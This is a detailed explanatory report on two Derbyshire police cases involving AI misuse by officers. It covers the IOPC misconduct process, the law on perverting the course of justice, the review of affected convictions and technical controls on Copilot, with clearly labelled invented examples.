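If the Derbyshire detective used a business version and the force kept the prompts, the IOPC could settle much of the case by reading them. The text would show whether the detective entered any case information. Investigators could also compare the times of the prompts with the entries in the decision log, which would help with the other allegations. For example, the comparison could show whether the detective asked for reasons an hour after recording a decision or asked for advice the day before.

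### How misuse comes to light

Somebody still has to look at the records. HMICFRS reported in January 2025 that Derbyshire Constabulary could monitor all its IT systems, on desktop and mobile devices, and made good use of this to look for signs of corruption. But only two of the 60 corruption intelligence files that inspectors examined began with the force's own proactive searches. Another 25 came from colleagues, 14 of them through a confidential reporting line.

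One reason was that the counter-corruption unit had too few people. Its staff told the inspectors that they sometimes paused proactive work when they were busy. The inspectors also found three files, including allegations that staff had misused IT systems, in which the force had missed chances to follow up intelligence or reduce the risk. The inspection took place in June 2024, almost a year before Derbyshire approved Copilot, so these findings cover the force's general ability to monitor its staff, not how it monitored Copilot.

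Derbyshire's deputy chief constable would authorise a purchase of new software only after the IT department had confirmed that it had consulted the counter-corruption unit, which needed to be able to audit the system. Copilot may not have gone through this check. The business chat version can come with a Microsoft licence that a force already has, so there may have been no purchase to authorise.

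Supervisors are another possible safeguard, but the American experiment with Draft One suggests they would struggle to detect Copilot use from the writing alone. They would do better to ask the officer, or to check any unusually polished log entry against the officer's notes.

Reports of the Derbyshire case mention an internal review of the detective's use of AI but not what prompted it. It could have been a tip from a colleague, an alert or a routine check.

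When asked, Dorset Police reported no disciplinary proceedings for misusing AI at work between January 2023 and May 2026. There may have been no misuse, or the force may not have noticed it, and a force that doesn't read any prompts would give the same answer in both cases.

A probationary officer in Warwickshire kept using police computers without a lawful policing purpose after the force had dealt with him through reflective practice, a way of handling lesser matters without formal discipline. In May 2026 the IOPC recommended regular reviews of system use by officers in that position. Warwickshire Police accepted this and will also periodically check staff who receive written warnings for misusing systems.

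This measure takes little staff time because a small team focuses on people with a known history. It would not catch a first offence, and no report suggests that the Derbyshire detective had a history of this kind. The Warwickshire case concerned police computer systems in general, so a force that copied the idea would need to make sure it covered Copilot.

### Whether a written ban is enough

A written ban works only if officers remember it, understand it and choose to obey it, and Derbyshire's reported mix of permitted and banned uses made this fairly hard. A tired detective with a long statement to read could break the rule by pasting the text into Copilot, and nothing would have stopped them unless the force had added technical controls. It is not known whether Derbyshire had any.

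Software can now enforce some of the ban. Data-loss controls scan a prompt for sensitive information and can stop Copilot from answering. A milder option lets Copilot answer a prompt that contains sensitive information but stops it from searching the web. Prompt blocking was not available for much of the period under investigation, since Microsoft (2025) planned a preview for mid-November 2025 and the finished version for late March 2026. It would be unfair to blame Derbyshire for lacking it in May 2025, but the force would have less of an excuse now because Microsoft includes it for all users of both business versions.

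The main objection to blocking is that it is imprecise. These controls work best on information with a fixed format, such as a passport or credit card number. A force could add its own crime reference numbers and the code names of its operations. But a sentence like "he said he'd come back if I reported it" has no fixed format, and it may be the most sensitive one in Holt's statement. Names are difficult too, because blocking every name would also stop an officer from drafting an email to a colleague.

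Suppose, as a made-up example, that a force's staff send Copilot 10,000 prompts a month, of which 100 contain case information. A filter catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would produce 80 correct alerts and 198 false ones, and miss 20 prompts that contain case information. Checking every alert for five minutes would take about 23 hours a month. Derbyshire's counter-corruption unit was already pausing work for lack of time.

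Monitoring has other drawbacks. Reviewers checking prompts to protect Holt's privacy would have to read her statement, so more people would see it. Officers who expect someone to review every question may stop asking sensible ones, such as how to word a bail condition. A few might switch to an AI app on their own phones, where the force couldn't see what they entered. For Holt, that would be worse than an officer breaking the rules in a business version of Copilot.

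These are good reasons not to block or read everything, but they don't justify relying on the written ban alone. A force could turn off web search, keep its Copilot logs for longer than 180 days and block the few kinds of data that software recognises reliably. It could also have someone read a small random sample of prompts each month. If one prompt in 100 contains case information, a sample of 200 would include two on average, enough for a chief constable to see that officers are ignoring the rule or have misunderstood it.

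A force could also allow case information in a business version of Copilot that it has properly assessed, as Kent Police does for some tasks. Officers would then have less reason to break the rules. But the force would rely more on Microsoft's security and its own file permissions, and would need to repeat the assessment whenever Microsoft changed the product. Between May 2025 and August 2026, Microsoft changed where it could process prompts, which companies' models could answer them and how the apps looked.

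## The criminal investigation of another Derbyshire officer

Derbyshire Constabulary is investigating one of its officers for allegedly perverting the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. The first reports appeared on 12 June 2026. This officer is not the detective whom the IOPC is investigating, and the possible consequences are more serious. Perverting the course of justice carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and if the allegation is true, prosecutors and courts may have relied on documents that misrepresented the evidence.

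### What the force and the CPS have confirmed

In a four-sentence statement that Police Professional published on 15 June, the force confirmed the criminal investigation, the suspected offence and the alleged use of AI in more than one case. It had removed the officer from frontline duties and had made no arrests. The force did not name the software, describe the documents or give the number of cases.

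The CPS had already said that it was in contact with defence teams and courts. It had not disclosed how many convictions it was reviewing, according to *England*, a short Irish Legal News report that seems to follow the Financial Times story of 13 October. At that point the police had still made no arrests and nobody had been charged.

The lack of an arrest is weak evidence either way. Police can interview a suspect by appointment, and they need a specific reason to arrest someone, such as stopping them from destroying evidence. Much of the evidence here may be on the force's own computers.

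Forces normally have to refer allegations of serious corruption to the IOPC. Neither Police Professional nor Irish Legal News reports whether Derbyshire did so here. A force investigating its own officer has an interest in the result, because widespread fabrication would raise questions about its supervisors. The CPS, which would decide whether to charge the officer, has an interest too, because its prosecutors may have relied on the officer's files. It would presumably want lawyers who had no part in those cases to make the decision.

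### What unnamed sources claim

Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. According to Irish Legal News, they claim that the officer used an AI chatbot to prepare victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. In a victim impact statement, officially called a "victim personal statement" in England and Wales, a victim describes how the crime has affected them. The judge can take it into account when deciding the sentence.

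The officer allegedly told the chatbot to give the statements as much impact as possible and to produce material likely to support a charge. One source said the officer had used "good-sounding words" to get results the officer believed were justified.

Irish Legal News also reports that the officer had worked on a number of rape investigations and other cases, and that a number of rape convictions are under review. The force's June statement does not mention rape. Even if the report is right, a review does not mean that anything is wrong with a particular conviction. The CPS might have to review a case just to confirm that the officer never used AI in it.

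These claims are specific and fit what the force has confirmed, but it is hard to tell how reliable they are, because a source may have read the officer's prompts or may be repeating what colleagues say.

Reports also differ on whether the officer is still at work. Irish Legal News describes the officer as suspended in one paragraph and as "removed from frontline duties" in the next. Neither measure is a finding of guilt. A suspended officer does not work at all, while an officer off frontline duties can still have a desk job. The force may have suspended the officer after its June statement, or journalists may be using "suspended" loosely.

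### A similar prompt in the Court of Appeal

The September judgment in *R v Gibson* documents an example of what the unnamed sources describe. Barristers Dolan and Hill explain that the offender had admitted four offences, including causing grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. He received 44 months in prison and tried to appeal, partly because a police officer had used AI to prepare the victim's personal statement.

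The officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer also quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for a statement that would put the offence in the higher harm category, and said the goal was "to achieve the highest sentence".

The statement drew on what the victim had told the police, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy. The sentencing judge seems to have thought so too, and relied on only two points in it, that the offender had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. She had said both in her interview. The court therefore held that the AI-written statement had not increased the sentence and rejected that ground of appeal, although it called the officer's use of AI "deplorable".

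By the time of the judgment, the officer was off frontline duties and under investigation over this and other cases. This closely resembles what Derbyshire Constabulary has said about its own officer. But Dolan and Hill name neither the officer nor the force, so their article does not establish that the two are the same person or that the judgment's findings apply to the Derbyshire officer.

Dolan and Hill think the court objected to the corruption of evidence, with AI as the means. Police officers have long written statements for witnesses, sometimes after a phone call. This is proper as long as the statement gives the witness's own account accurately and without argument, and the witness checks it, accepts it as true and signs it.

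### What prosecutors would have to prove

Perverting the course of justice is a common-law offence, which means that judges developed it through their decisions. To convict someone, a jury has to be sure of four things:

1. An act. The defendant did something, such as writing a false statement or threatening a witness. Simply failing to do something is not normally enough.
2. A course of justice. There was a court case or a criminal investigation for the act to interfere with, or one was about to begin.
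3. A tendency to pervert it. The act could have led to an injustice. It doesn't matter whether it did, so an officer could be guilty even if a prosecutor spotted the false document at once.
4. Intent. The defendant meant to pervert the course of justice, or meant to do something that would have perverted it if the plan had worked. Carelessness is not enough.

The first two would probably be easy to prove against an officer who put an AI-written document in a case file. Intent would be much harder to prove. Someone who writes a false sentence by hand usually knows that they have made it up, but a chatbot can add one that the officer neither wanted nor noticed. An officer to whom this happened would have a complete defence, but an officer who knew the sentence was false could claim the same thing.

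The prompts would therefore be the most useful evidence. A request to correct spelling would support an innocent explanation, while a request to invent details would be very hard to reconcile with one. Many prompts would be ambiguous. "Make this as powerful as possible" could be a request to choose the strongest parts of what she said or to add anything that would strengthen it.

An officer's belief that the suspect is guilty is no defence, because an officer who knowingly uses false evidence against a guilty person still intends the court to decide the case on a false basis. If the Derbyshire officer did think the results were justified, as one source claims, that might explain the motive.

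### Three invented examples

These examples return to the invented case in which Detective Sergeant Cole is investigating Paul Dyer for allegedly assaulting Karen Holt. They do not describe what the Derbyshire officer allegedly did.

Holt truthfully says, "I don't hardly sleep. Every time there's a car I'm up and looking." Cole asks Copilot to correct the grammar, and it produces "I hardly sleep. Every time I hear a car, I get up and look." Holt reads this, agrees with it and signs. Cole has created a document for court, but it doesn't tend to mislead anyone and she doesn't intend it to. She has committed no crime, although she would have broken the rules in some forces, including Kent.

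**Adding feelings.** Cole asks Copilot for the most moving statement possible, and it adds, "I relive the attack every night and will never trust anyone again." Holt has said nothing of the kind. If Cole knows this and submits the statement to get Dyer a longer sentence, she has probably committed the offence. Many victims and officers want a long sentence, and that alone isn't a crime.

Suppose instead that Holt reads the new sentence and says, "Yes, that's exactly it." Cole has still attributed words to Holt that she didn't say, and a defence lawyer could press that point hard, but the words may be true. It would then be hard to prove that Cole meant to mislead the court. If Cole never compared the draft with the interview, she was careless, perhaps badly so, which is a matter for misconduct proceedings.

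Holt first told the ambulance crew that she had fallen, which weakens the prosecution case. Cole asks Copilot to summarise the case for prosecutors and leave out that statement. The offence requires an act, and sending a misleading summary is one. The summary could lead to a charge on a false basis, and the instruction is strong evidence that Cole wanted that. The case against Cole would be weaker if she had included the ambulance record, clearly labelled, in the same file, because someone trying to hide the statement would be unlikely to hand it over.

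Copilot could also have left out Holt's first account when condensing the material, without being told to. The prosecutor would receive the same misleading document, but Cole would have had no criminal intent unless she noticed the omission and sent the summary anyway. Only her prompts, and perhaps her edits, would show which had happened.

A signed declaration about AI could make intent easier to prove. Dolan and Hill suggest changing the statement of truth so that witnesses who sign it confirm that the words are their own and were not produced by AI. The Civil Justice Council, an advisory body, has recommended something similar for factual witnesses in civil cases. In the Holt example, the declaration would help most if the officer also had to sign it, since Holt might not know that Cole had used Copilot.

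### How one altered summary could affect a case

Suppose Cole's summary says Holt "has always maintained" that Dyer punched her. The CPS lawyer has to decide whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. Holt's first account, that she fell, would not necessarily prevent a charge, because victims of domestic abuse often hide the cause of their injuries. But a lawyer who didn't know about that account might charge Dyer the same day, without getting the ambulance record or having someone ask Holt why she had said she fell.

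The mistake could then affect disclosure. If the schedule of unused material lists the record only as "ambulance notes", a prosecutor who believes Holt's account never changed has little reason to read the notes.

The case against Dyer now looks strong to his solicitor. A defendant who pleads guilty at the first opportunity can normally get a third off the sentence, so Dyer has to decide quickly. If he admits the assault, the summary will have helped to convict him without a jury hearing the evidence or anyone questioning Holt or the ambulance crew.

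If Dyer pleads not guilty, the omission is more likely to be found. Holt gives evidence in person, and the jury normally never sees Cole's summary. The defence might get the ambulance record before the trial or hear about it when a paramedic is questioned. But Holt could suffer for what Cole did, because her first account, which has an innocent explanation, will sound much worse to a jury if the police appear to have hidden it.

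The summary could matter again at sentencing, because after a guilty plea the prosecutor describes the offence to the judge, often using what the police wrote. If the file also contains an embellished victim personal statement, the judge might place the assault in a higher harm category, which can add months to the sentence.

Altered documents are therefore most dangerous in cases that end in guilty pleas, where they get the least scrutiny. A review that focused on contested trials because they look more serious could miss the people most harmed by altered summaries.

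### Finding and reviewing the affected cases

Neither the force nor the CPS appears to have published its method for reviewing the Derbyshire officer's cases. A thorough review would probably involve these steps:

1. List every case the officer worked on, including those that other officers led. Start with people who are in prison or awaiting trial.
2. Recover the officer's prompts, the AI system's answers and any earlier drafts.
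3. Compare each finished document with its source, such as an interview recording or an officer's notes.
4. Decide whether any difference could have affected the charge, plea, verdict or sentence.
5. Tell the defence about anything it is entitled to know.

Recovering the prompts could save reviewers a lot of work. If the officer used a force account, reviewers may be able to search for every document that involved AI. If the officer used a chatbot on a personal phone, reviewers might have to compare every statement and summary with its source by hand, which is possible only if the source survives. In *Gibson*, the court could check against the interview transcript that the balaclava and the victim's fear were real. If an officer spoke to a victim by phone and kept no notes, reviewers may have to ask the victim what they said, perhaps years later.

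Courts are finding more undisclosed AI use. *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (Закон і Бізнес, 2026) cites the Guardian's report that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 affected court cases in England and Wales in 2026. Lawyers and people representing themselves were responsible for some, and in November a CPS lawyer cited a precedent that did not exist. The count comes from published judgments, so it leaves out cases where nobody noticed the AI use or no judge wrote about it. A plea hearing based on an altered police summary could easily be missing for both reasons.

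The stage of the case determines what the defence learns. Before or during a trial, the prosecution's ordinary duty of disclosure would usually cover evidence that an officer had altered a statement, and perhaps evidence that the same officer had altered statements in other cases. If Cole had altered another victim's statement, Dyer's lawyers would have good reason to question everything she wrote about Holt.

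The duty to disclose is narrower after a conviction. Prosecutors should disclose new material that might cast doubt on the safety of the conviction, but a convicted person has no general right to search the police file for problems. Someone convicted after an investigation by the Derbyshire officer may therefore depend heavily on the CPS to recognise that a document matters.

A useful letter to the defence would identify the suspect document, explain what the officer had asked the AI system to do and enclose the original interview. The CPS may be reluctant to give this much detail while the officer is under investigation, because it could influence witnesses or alert a suspect to the evidence. That concern is reasonable for a few weeks, but it is harder to defend if someone spends the whole of a long inquiry in prison without knowing they may have grounds for an appeal.

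### When an appeal court treats a conviction as unsafe

Under the Criminal Appeal Act 1968, the Court of Appeal must allow an appeal against conviction if it thinks the conviction is unsafe, and dismiss it if not. The Act does not define "unsafe", but a person can win an appeal without proving their innocence. When new evidence emerges, the judges form their own view of its importance, and often check that view by asking whether the evidence might reasonably have led the jury to a different verdict.

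The court does not have to hear new evidence. It considers whether the evidence is believable, whether the trial court could have admitted it and whether the defence had a good reason for not using it at the time. Dyer would have a strong reason if the police had hidden the ambulance record from him.

Some new evidence bears directly on the central issue in a case. LCCSA (2026), a London solicitors' association, lists a recent appeal involving a complainant who admitted having lied at trial. Proof that an officer used AI on a document is less direct, and the court would want to know what difference the document made.

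An error can make one conviction unsafe but not another from the same trial. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *qebrief crime newsletter june 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which the written directions to the jury misstated the burden of proof for self-defence. The Court of Appeal quashed two defendants' manslaughter convictions but left a third defendant's murder conviction in place because the mistake had not affected it.

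The effect of any misuse also depends on the kind of document. A victim personal statement normally reaches the judge after the defendant has pleaded guilty or a jury has convicted. If an officer added feelings to it, the sentence might be too long, but the conviction would probably be safe. A summary that hid a weakness in the case could undermine the conviction, especially if the defence never learned about the weakness. If the alleged misuse in Derbyshire mostly involved victims' statements, there may be more appeals against sentence than overturned convictions.

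The court is more reluctant to overturn a conviction when the defendant pleaded guilty, and learning later that the prosecution's case was weaker than it looked is not usually enough. It can still intervene if something seriously undermined the defendant's freedom to choose a plea, or if official misconduct was so grave that the prosecution should never have gone ahead. Defendants who plead guilty could therefore find it hardest to appeal, and they also have the least chance to discover that a summary was altered.

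An officer's dishonesty can also affect cases that didn't involve AI, so the Derbyshire review could include some of them. Suppose a defendant was convicted mainly because an officer said he had confessed in a corridor. If a jury later found that the officer had fabricated statements in other cases, the Court of Appeal might no longer trust the confession.

### What a review costs victims and defendants

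Appeals can take years. In July 2025, the Court of Appeal quashed a man's murder conviction for the second time, after he had spent more than 25 years in custody (*R v Plummer*, described in Doughty Street Chambers' *Criminal Appeals Bulletin*). The Justice Gap's *Danny Major finally returns to the Court of Appeal* reports that Major, a former police officer, waited ten years for his case to return to the court after a report had appeared to vindicate him. Neither case was about AI, and both are extreme, but a defendant could finish a two-year sentence before even a much quicker appeal was over.

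A person normally has 28 days to seek permission to appeal against a conviction. Anyone who first learns of a problem from the Derbyshire review will probably need an extension. Someone who has already appealed and lost will usually have to apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that can send a case back to court.

Victims may suffer greatly for something they did not do. An officer may contact a woman about a case she thought was over, show her a statement with her signature on it that she has not read in years, and ask which parts she really said. If the court quashes the conviction and orders a retrial, she may have to give evidence again, and the defence can ask why her new account differs from the one that AI helped to write.

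A rape trial at Lewes Crown Court shows how badly a dispute over AI can affect a complainant. The judge stopped the trial part-way through after it emerged that the complainant herself had used AI to help prepare for court. According to the Law Gazette, the Court of Appeal allowed the prosecution's appeal in the case, *R v FGD*, and called for the bodies responsible for criminal procedure, prosecutions and policing to regulate AI in criminal proceedings. The court thought the case was "unlikely to be an isolated example".

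The court ordered a retrial as soon as possible, so she may have to go through the process again. According to Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use*, the appeal judges said the trial judge was wrong to conclude that the defendant could not have a fair trial. They want lawyers to explore every way a trial could deal with possible unfairness before a judge decides whether to stop it.

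That advice would suit any unfinished case in the Derbyshire review. A judge could exclude an altered statement, allow the defence to question the officer who wrote it, or give the victim time to make a new one. These steps could protect the defendant without automatically ending a case that has other good evidence. Fewer options remain once a case is over, which is a strong reason to review pending cases early.

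### The two Derbyshire cases compared

| | The detective | The other officer |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | IOPC | Derbyshire Constabulary |
| Allegation | Using Copilot to help make and justify decisions, and entering sensitive case information | Using AI to create evidential material in a number of cases |
| Legal test | Whether the detective breached the Standards of Professional Behaviour seriously enough to justify dismissal | Whether the officer did something that tended to pervert the course of justice, and intended to pervert it |
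| Possible outcome | Anything from no further action to dismissal | No charge, acquittal, or conviction with a maximum sentence of life; misconduct proceedings could also follow |
| Status | Under investigation, with a gross misconduct notice | Under criminal investigation; no arrest or charge when Irish Legal News reported |

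## How the misconduct process works and where it could lead

The IOPC's investigation of the Derbyshire detective could end with no further action, advice, a warning or dismissal. Dismissal would require the IOPC to decide that there was a case to answer and a panel to find gross misconduct at a hearing.

The rules come mainly from the Police Reform Act 2002, which gives the IOPC its powers, and the Police (Conduct) Regulations 2020, which cover hearings and penalties.

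### Referral and the choice of investigator

A force must refer certain matters to the IOPC, including deaths and serious injuries after police contact, serious corruption, and suspected crimes that can carry seven years or more in prison. It may also refer other matters it considers grave or exceptional enough. Derbyshire Constabulary referred the detective voluntarily, so it presumably didn't think the alleged conduct required referral. This suggests the force did not suspect a serious crime in June 2026, although the IOPC could take a different view as it collects evidence.

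In its newsletter for complaint handlers, *Oversight August 2026 issue* (2026), the IOPC tells forces to make mandatory referrals as soon as possible, even at weekends. Derbyshire carried out an internal review before its voluntary referral. If that review was long, investigators could have lost access to some of Copilot's audit logs.

After a referral, the IOPC can use its own investigators, direct a force's investigators, leave the investigation to the force or decide that no investigation is needed. It rarely uses its own investigators. In 2025/26 it received 7,088 referrals and opened 316 independent investigations, about one for every 22 referrals.

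Independent investigations are even rarer for complaints from the public. Derbyshire finalised 4,005 allegations from such complaints in the same year, according to the IOPC's *Police Complaints Information Bulletin*. The force investigated 182 of them itself, and none were investigated independently.

The detective's case is therefore unusual, but that doesn't make the allegations much more or less likely to be true. The IOPC decides how to investigate based on how serious the matter is and what the public interest requires. Alleged misuse of software that every force can buy would be a good reason to take a case, even if the initial evidence were weak.

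### Severity assessment, notice and interview

After consulting the force, the investigators first make a severity assessment, deciding whether the alleged conduct, if proved, would be misconduct, gross misconduct or neither. Misconduct is a breach of the Standards of Professional Behaviour serious enough to justify disciplinary action, meaning at least a written warning. The detective's gross misconduct notice shows that the investigators put the alleged conduct in the more serious category, though they can lower that assessment later.

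The notice must explain which standards the alleged conduct may have breached. The officer then normally has ten working days to respond, and can get help from a "police friend", usually a colleague or a staff association representative who is not involved in the case.

Investigators collect documents, take witness statements and interview the officer. In the detective's case, the most useful documents would probably be the Copilot prompts, the decision logs, the full terms of the force's approval and any training records. It is not known whether the IOPC has interviewed the detective.

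Staying silent in a misconduct interview is risky. Suppose Detective Sergeant Cole, from the invented bail case, told a hearing that her supervisor had asked her to paste Karen Holt's statement into Copilot. If she hadn't mentioned this in her interview, the panel could consider that when deciding whether to believe her.

### The case to answer test

At the end of the investigation, the IOPC sends its report to the force and asks for the force's views. It then decides whether the officer has a case to answer, which means a reasonable panel could find misconduct or gross misconduct on the evidence. The IOPC doesn't have to think a panel would do so. It can direct the force to bring proceedings even if the force disagrees.

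Suppose a prompt containing Holt's statement came from Cole's account, and Cole says she had left her laptop unlocked and a colleague must have typed it. A reasonable panel could disbelieve her, so she would have a case to answer.

The colleague then gives evidence at the hearing, and the panel decides whether Cole probably typed the prompt. This standard of proof is called the balance of probabilities. If the panel put the chance at 60 per cent, it would find that she did. A criminal jury with the same view of the evidence would have to acquit her, because it must be sure to convict.

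### Hearing, penalties and appeal

If the IOPC finds a case to answer for gross misconduct, the officer normally faces a hearing, which is usually open to the public. A case to answer for misconduct alone normally leads to a private meeting, which cannot end in dismissal. How much the public learns about the detective's alleged use of Copilot may therefore depend on how serious the IOPC thinks it was.

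Since May 2024, a chief constable or another senior officer has chaired most hearings. The chair sits with two independent members, and a lawyer advises them. This could be awkward in Derbyshire because the chief constable is responsible for how the force uses AI, and the detective might argue that the force explained its rules badly. Officers can object to a panel member who may not be impartial.

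The panel decides what happened, whether it amounted to misconduct or gross misconduct, and what penalty to impose. It can give a written or final written warning, reduce the officer's rank, or dismiss them without notice.

A rule change in 2025 made dismissal the expected penalty for gross misconduct unless the circumstances are exceptional. Before that, a panel that found gross misconduct could more easily give the officer only a final written warning. Much of any hearing about the detective would therefore probably be spent arguing whether a proven breach was gross misconduct or only misconduct.

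In 2025, forces also gained a clearer power to dismiss officers who cannot keep their vetting clearance, so an officer who is not dismissed at a misconduct hearing could still lose their job. This seems much more likely after a finding of dishonesty than after one careless use of Copilot.

An officer can appeal to a Police Appeals Tribunal, which does not simply repeat the hearing. The grounds for appeal are that the finding or penalty was unreasonable, that important new evidence has emerged, or that the process was unfair.

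### If the detective resigned

Resigning would not stop the investigation, and a panel could still hold a gross misconduct hearing. The panel could not dismiss an officer who had already left, but it could find that the officer would have been dismissed. A Warwickshire detective left before his accelerated hearing in April 2026, but the panel still found that he had committed gross misconduct and would have been dismissed, according to the IOPC's *Gross misconduct found against Warwickshire Police officer* (2026).

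A former officer in that position goes on the police barred list and cannot work for the police again. The list also covers police staff and special constables, according to the IOPC's *Information for police*. Resigning might spare the detective an appearance at a hearing, but it would not prevent a ban from police work.

An unrelated Derbyshire case shows how the process works. According to the IOPC's *Ex-Derbyshire detective jailed over fatal collision* (2026), a detective used an unmarked police car for up to 18 private trips in about four months and logged none of them. He resigned shortly before an accelerated hearing in August 2024. Forces use these hearings when they already have enough evidence and removing the officer quickly is in the public interest. The detective admitted breaching three standards, including those on honesty and integrity and on orders and instructions, and the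 hearing concluded that the force would have dismissed him if he had not resigned.

### If investigators suspected a crime

If the IOPC came to suspect the detective of a crime, it would have to tell the detective and conduct any interview about the suspected crime under criminal caution. It could then send a file to the CPS. Misconduct proceedings can go ahead before a trial only if they would not prejudice the trial. An acquittal would not necessarily end the misconduct case, because a misconduct panel needs less proof than a jury.

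Criminal proceedings can also delay publicity. The former detective in the car case killed a pedestrian while driving in September 2021. The IOPC sent its file on the collision to the CPS in May 2023, and a court jailed him in July 2026. Nobody could report the 2024 misconduct hearing until the criminal case was over. If prosecutors charged the Copilot detective, the public might also have to wait years for an account of what happened.

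The allegation about case information seems the most likely to raise a criminal question, under section 170 of the Data Protection Act. Police employees have gone to prison for misusing information, but for much worse conduct than anything reported here. The IOPC's *Call handlers jailed for misusing police systems* describes two 22-year-olds who were jailed on 3 September 2026 after being charged with misconduct in public office. One had admitted passing sensitive information to a known criminal. Typing a witness's name into a force's own Copilot account to get a summary would be far less serious.

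### How long the process could take

For public complaints finalised in 2025/26, allegations that the IOPC investigated independently took an average of 338 working days, or about 16 months. Forces' own investigations averaged 228 working days nationally and 134 in Derbyshire. The IOPC takes on more serious cases, so its longer average doesn't show that its investigators are less efficient.

The detective's case began with a referral from the force, so these figures are only a rough guide. An investigation of average length, counted from the referral on 23 June 2026, would end in late October 2027. A hearing normally has to start within 100 working days of the officer receiving the papers for it, so the case could easily run into spring 2028.

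Police regulations require a written report on any investigation that lasts more than 12 months, and another every six months after that. If the detective's case took the average time, it would need one such report. Investigators must explain the delay in the report, but this requirement doesn't set a deadline for finishing.

The case could be quicker if the force kept all the Copilot prompts. It could take much longer if investigators have to examine every decision in several large investigations to work out which ones Copilot influenced.

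### Which professional standards the allegations could engage

There is no specific professional standard for AI, so the IOPC would have to connect the alleged conduct to the general standards in the regulations. No report lists the standards cited in the detective's notice, so the matches below are only the most likely ones.

| Alleged conduct | Standard it could engage | What would make it a breach |
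|---|---|---|
| Using Copilot to formulate policy decisions | Duties and responsibilities: officers must be diligent | Adopting an answer without considering the facts |
| Using Copilot to assess and manage risk | Duties and responsibilities | Leaving someone in danger by relying on an assessment that the officer had not checked |
| Using Copilot to justify decisions | Honesty and integrity, or duties and responsibilities | Knowingly presenting invented reasons as the officer's own, or carelessly approving them |
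| Entering sensitive case information | Orders and instructions; confidentiality | Breaking the force's ban; disclosing information outside the proper course of police duties |

The allegation that the detective put case information into an AI tool should be the easiest to prove. The standard on orders and instructions requires officers to follow force policies, and Derbyshire reportedly had a policy against doing this. Investigators would mainly need the prompt and proof of who typed it. A breach of confidentiality would be harder to prove, because the detective could argue that summarising a statement for an investigation was a proper police purpose.

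A breach of the honesty standard would be the most likely to end the detective's career. In *Salter v Chief Constable of Dorset* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that dismissal would almost always follow when an officer had been dishonest in operational work. A false account of why a detective released a suspect would probably count, but the panel would have to find that the detective knew the account was false or misleading, and using Copilot to write it would not prove that.

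The policy and risk allegations fall between these. An officer who asked Copilot for options, checked them against the evidence and chose one for good reasons might have been diligent. If the officer broke the ban on case information while doing so, that would be a separate breach.

### Two invented sets of findings

The two sets of findings below are invented, and neither describes the Derbyshire detective. They concern Cole, the sergeant from the bail case, and Reeve, a detective inspector who leads serious investigations. Both work under rules like those Derbyshire reportedly has.

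| | Cole | Reeve |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Pasted Holt's statement into the force's version of Copilot to get a summary | Pasted in witnesses' details and had Copilot write the reasons in his decision logs |
| Knowledge of the rules | The ban was in an email that covered 11 other topics | He had explained the ban to his own team |
| Training | None | A half-day course |
| Repetition | Twice in one week | 40 log entries over seven months |
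| Concealment | Told her supervisor as soon as she realised | Told his supervisor that he had written every entry himself |
| Harm | None found | Copilot left out a threat to a witness, who got no alarm and was later attacked |

Cole broke the rule, but a warning would seem harsh. She would probably go through reflective practice, in which an officer and a supervisor discuss what went wrong and agree how to prevent it. The IOPC has closed other cases without disciplinary action. Its *Oversight February 2026 issue* (2026) describes an investigation that followed a fatal road collision. Officers had used inappropriate language towards the man who died, and the IOPC found no misconduct but recommended learning for one officer.

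Cole's case would be more serious if she had taken the course and kept pasting statements for a month after a reminder. A panel could reasonably call that misconduct and give her a written warning. She would have ignored a clear instruction, but she wouldn't have lied to anyone or put Holt in danger.

Reeve would almost certainly face a finding of gross misconduct, even if nobody had attacked the witness, because he lied to his supervisor about records that courts might rely on.

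Reeve would have a better chance if he had told his supervisor the truth. He could say that he had read each entry and agreed with it. The panel might still find gross misconduct, because he broke a rule 40 times despite knowing it well and missed a threat a careful reader would have caught. Removing the half-day course from the findings would hardly help him, since he had taught the rule to others.

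The harm a mistake causes depends partly on luck. If two officers each overlooked the same kind of threat to a witness, and someone attacked only one of the witnesses, the officers would have been equally careless. A panel would probably still treat the case with the injured witness as more serious, because it has to consider public confidence as well as the officer's fault.

### The warning about "accidental" misconduct

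On 13 October 2026, the IOPC published a news item headlined "Officers at risk of ‘accidental’ AI misconduct, IOPC warns". Nine days later, it published its statement about the detective under a separate headline.

Misconduct can be accidental, because an officer can breach some professional standards without meaning to. For example, an officer who carelessly pasted a witness statement into the wrong Copilot account could breach the standard on confidentiality, though the breach would normally be less serious if it was an honest mistake.

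The warning came almost four months after the detective's referral, so it could not have influenced the alleged conduct. It also isn't evidence that the IOPC thinks the detective made an innocent mistake. The detective could still cite it as a sign that the IOPC sees a wider problem.

That argument would work best for the allegation about case information, because an officer could easily forget that a long document contains a victim's address. Asking Copilot to justify a decision is hard to do by accident. An officer might not realise that this was wrong, but that would be a misunderstanding of the rules rather than a slip.

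### Individual blame and organisational failure

The argument for blaming an individual is that Derbyshire police reportedly told officers not to enter sensitive information into AI tools, and a senior detective should understand why. Senior detectives also sign decision logs knowing that courts and coroners may rely on them. If officers could avoid discipline by saying that software was new, standards would be weakest when a force introduced risky tools.

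The argument for organisational failure is also strong. Derbyshire's officers had Copilot for 15 months before the national course was announced. The rules they worked under were easy to misread, and the force may have offered no training of its own.

Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar* argues that public authorities need AI frameworks, risk assessments and training because staff increasingly use AI without oversight. This only partly fits Derbyshire, where the force knew its officers had Copilot and the more relevant question is whether it knew how they used it.

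Senior leaders made the decisions that gave officers access to AI. Most police AI projects in England and Wales have been chief officers' own initiatives, paid for from their core budgets, according to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*. If Derbyshire has no choice but to use AI, as its police and crime commissioner said in Bisknell's report, the force has a particular duty to make the rules easy to follow, because busy officers will look for ways to save time.

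Investigators could test the organisational argument by examining how other Derbyshire detectives used Copilot. Suppose 40 out of 100 had pasted in case material. Disciplining one of them severely would look unfair, and the force would have good reason to change its training. If only one had done so, poor training would be a much weaker explanation.

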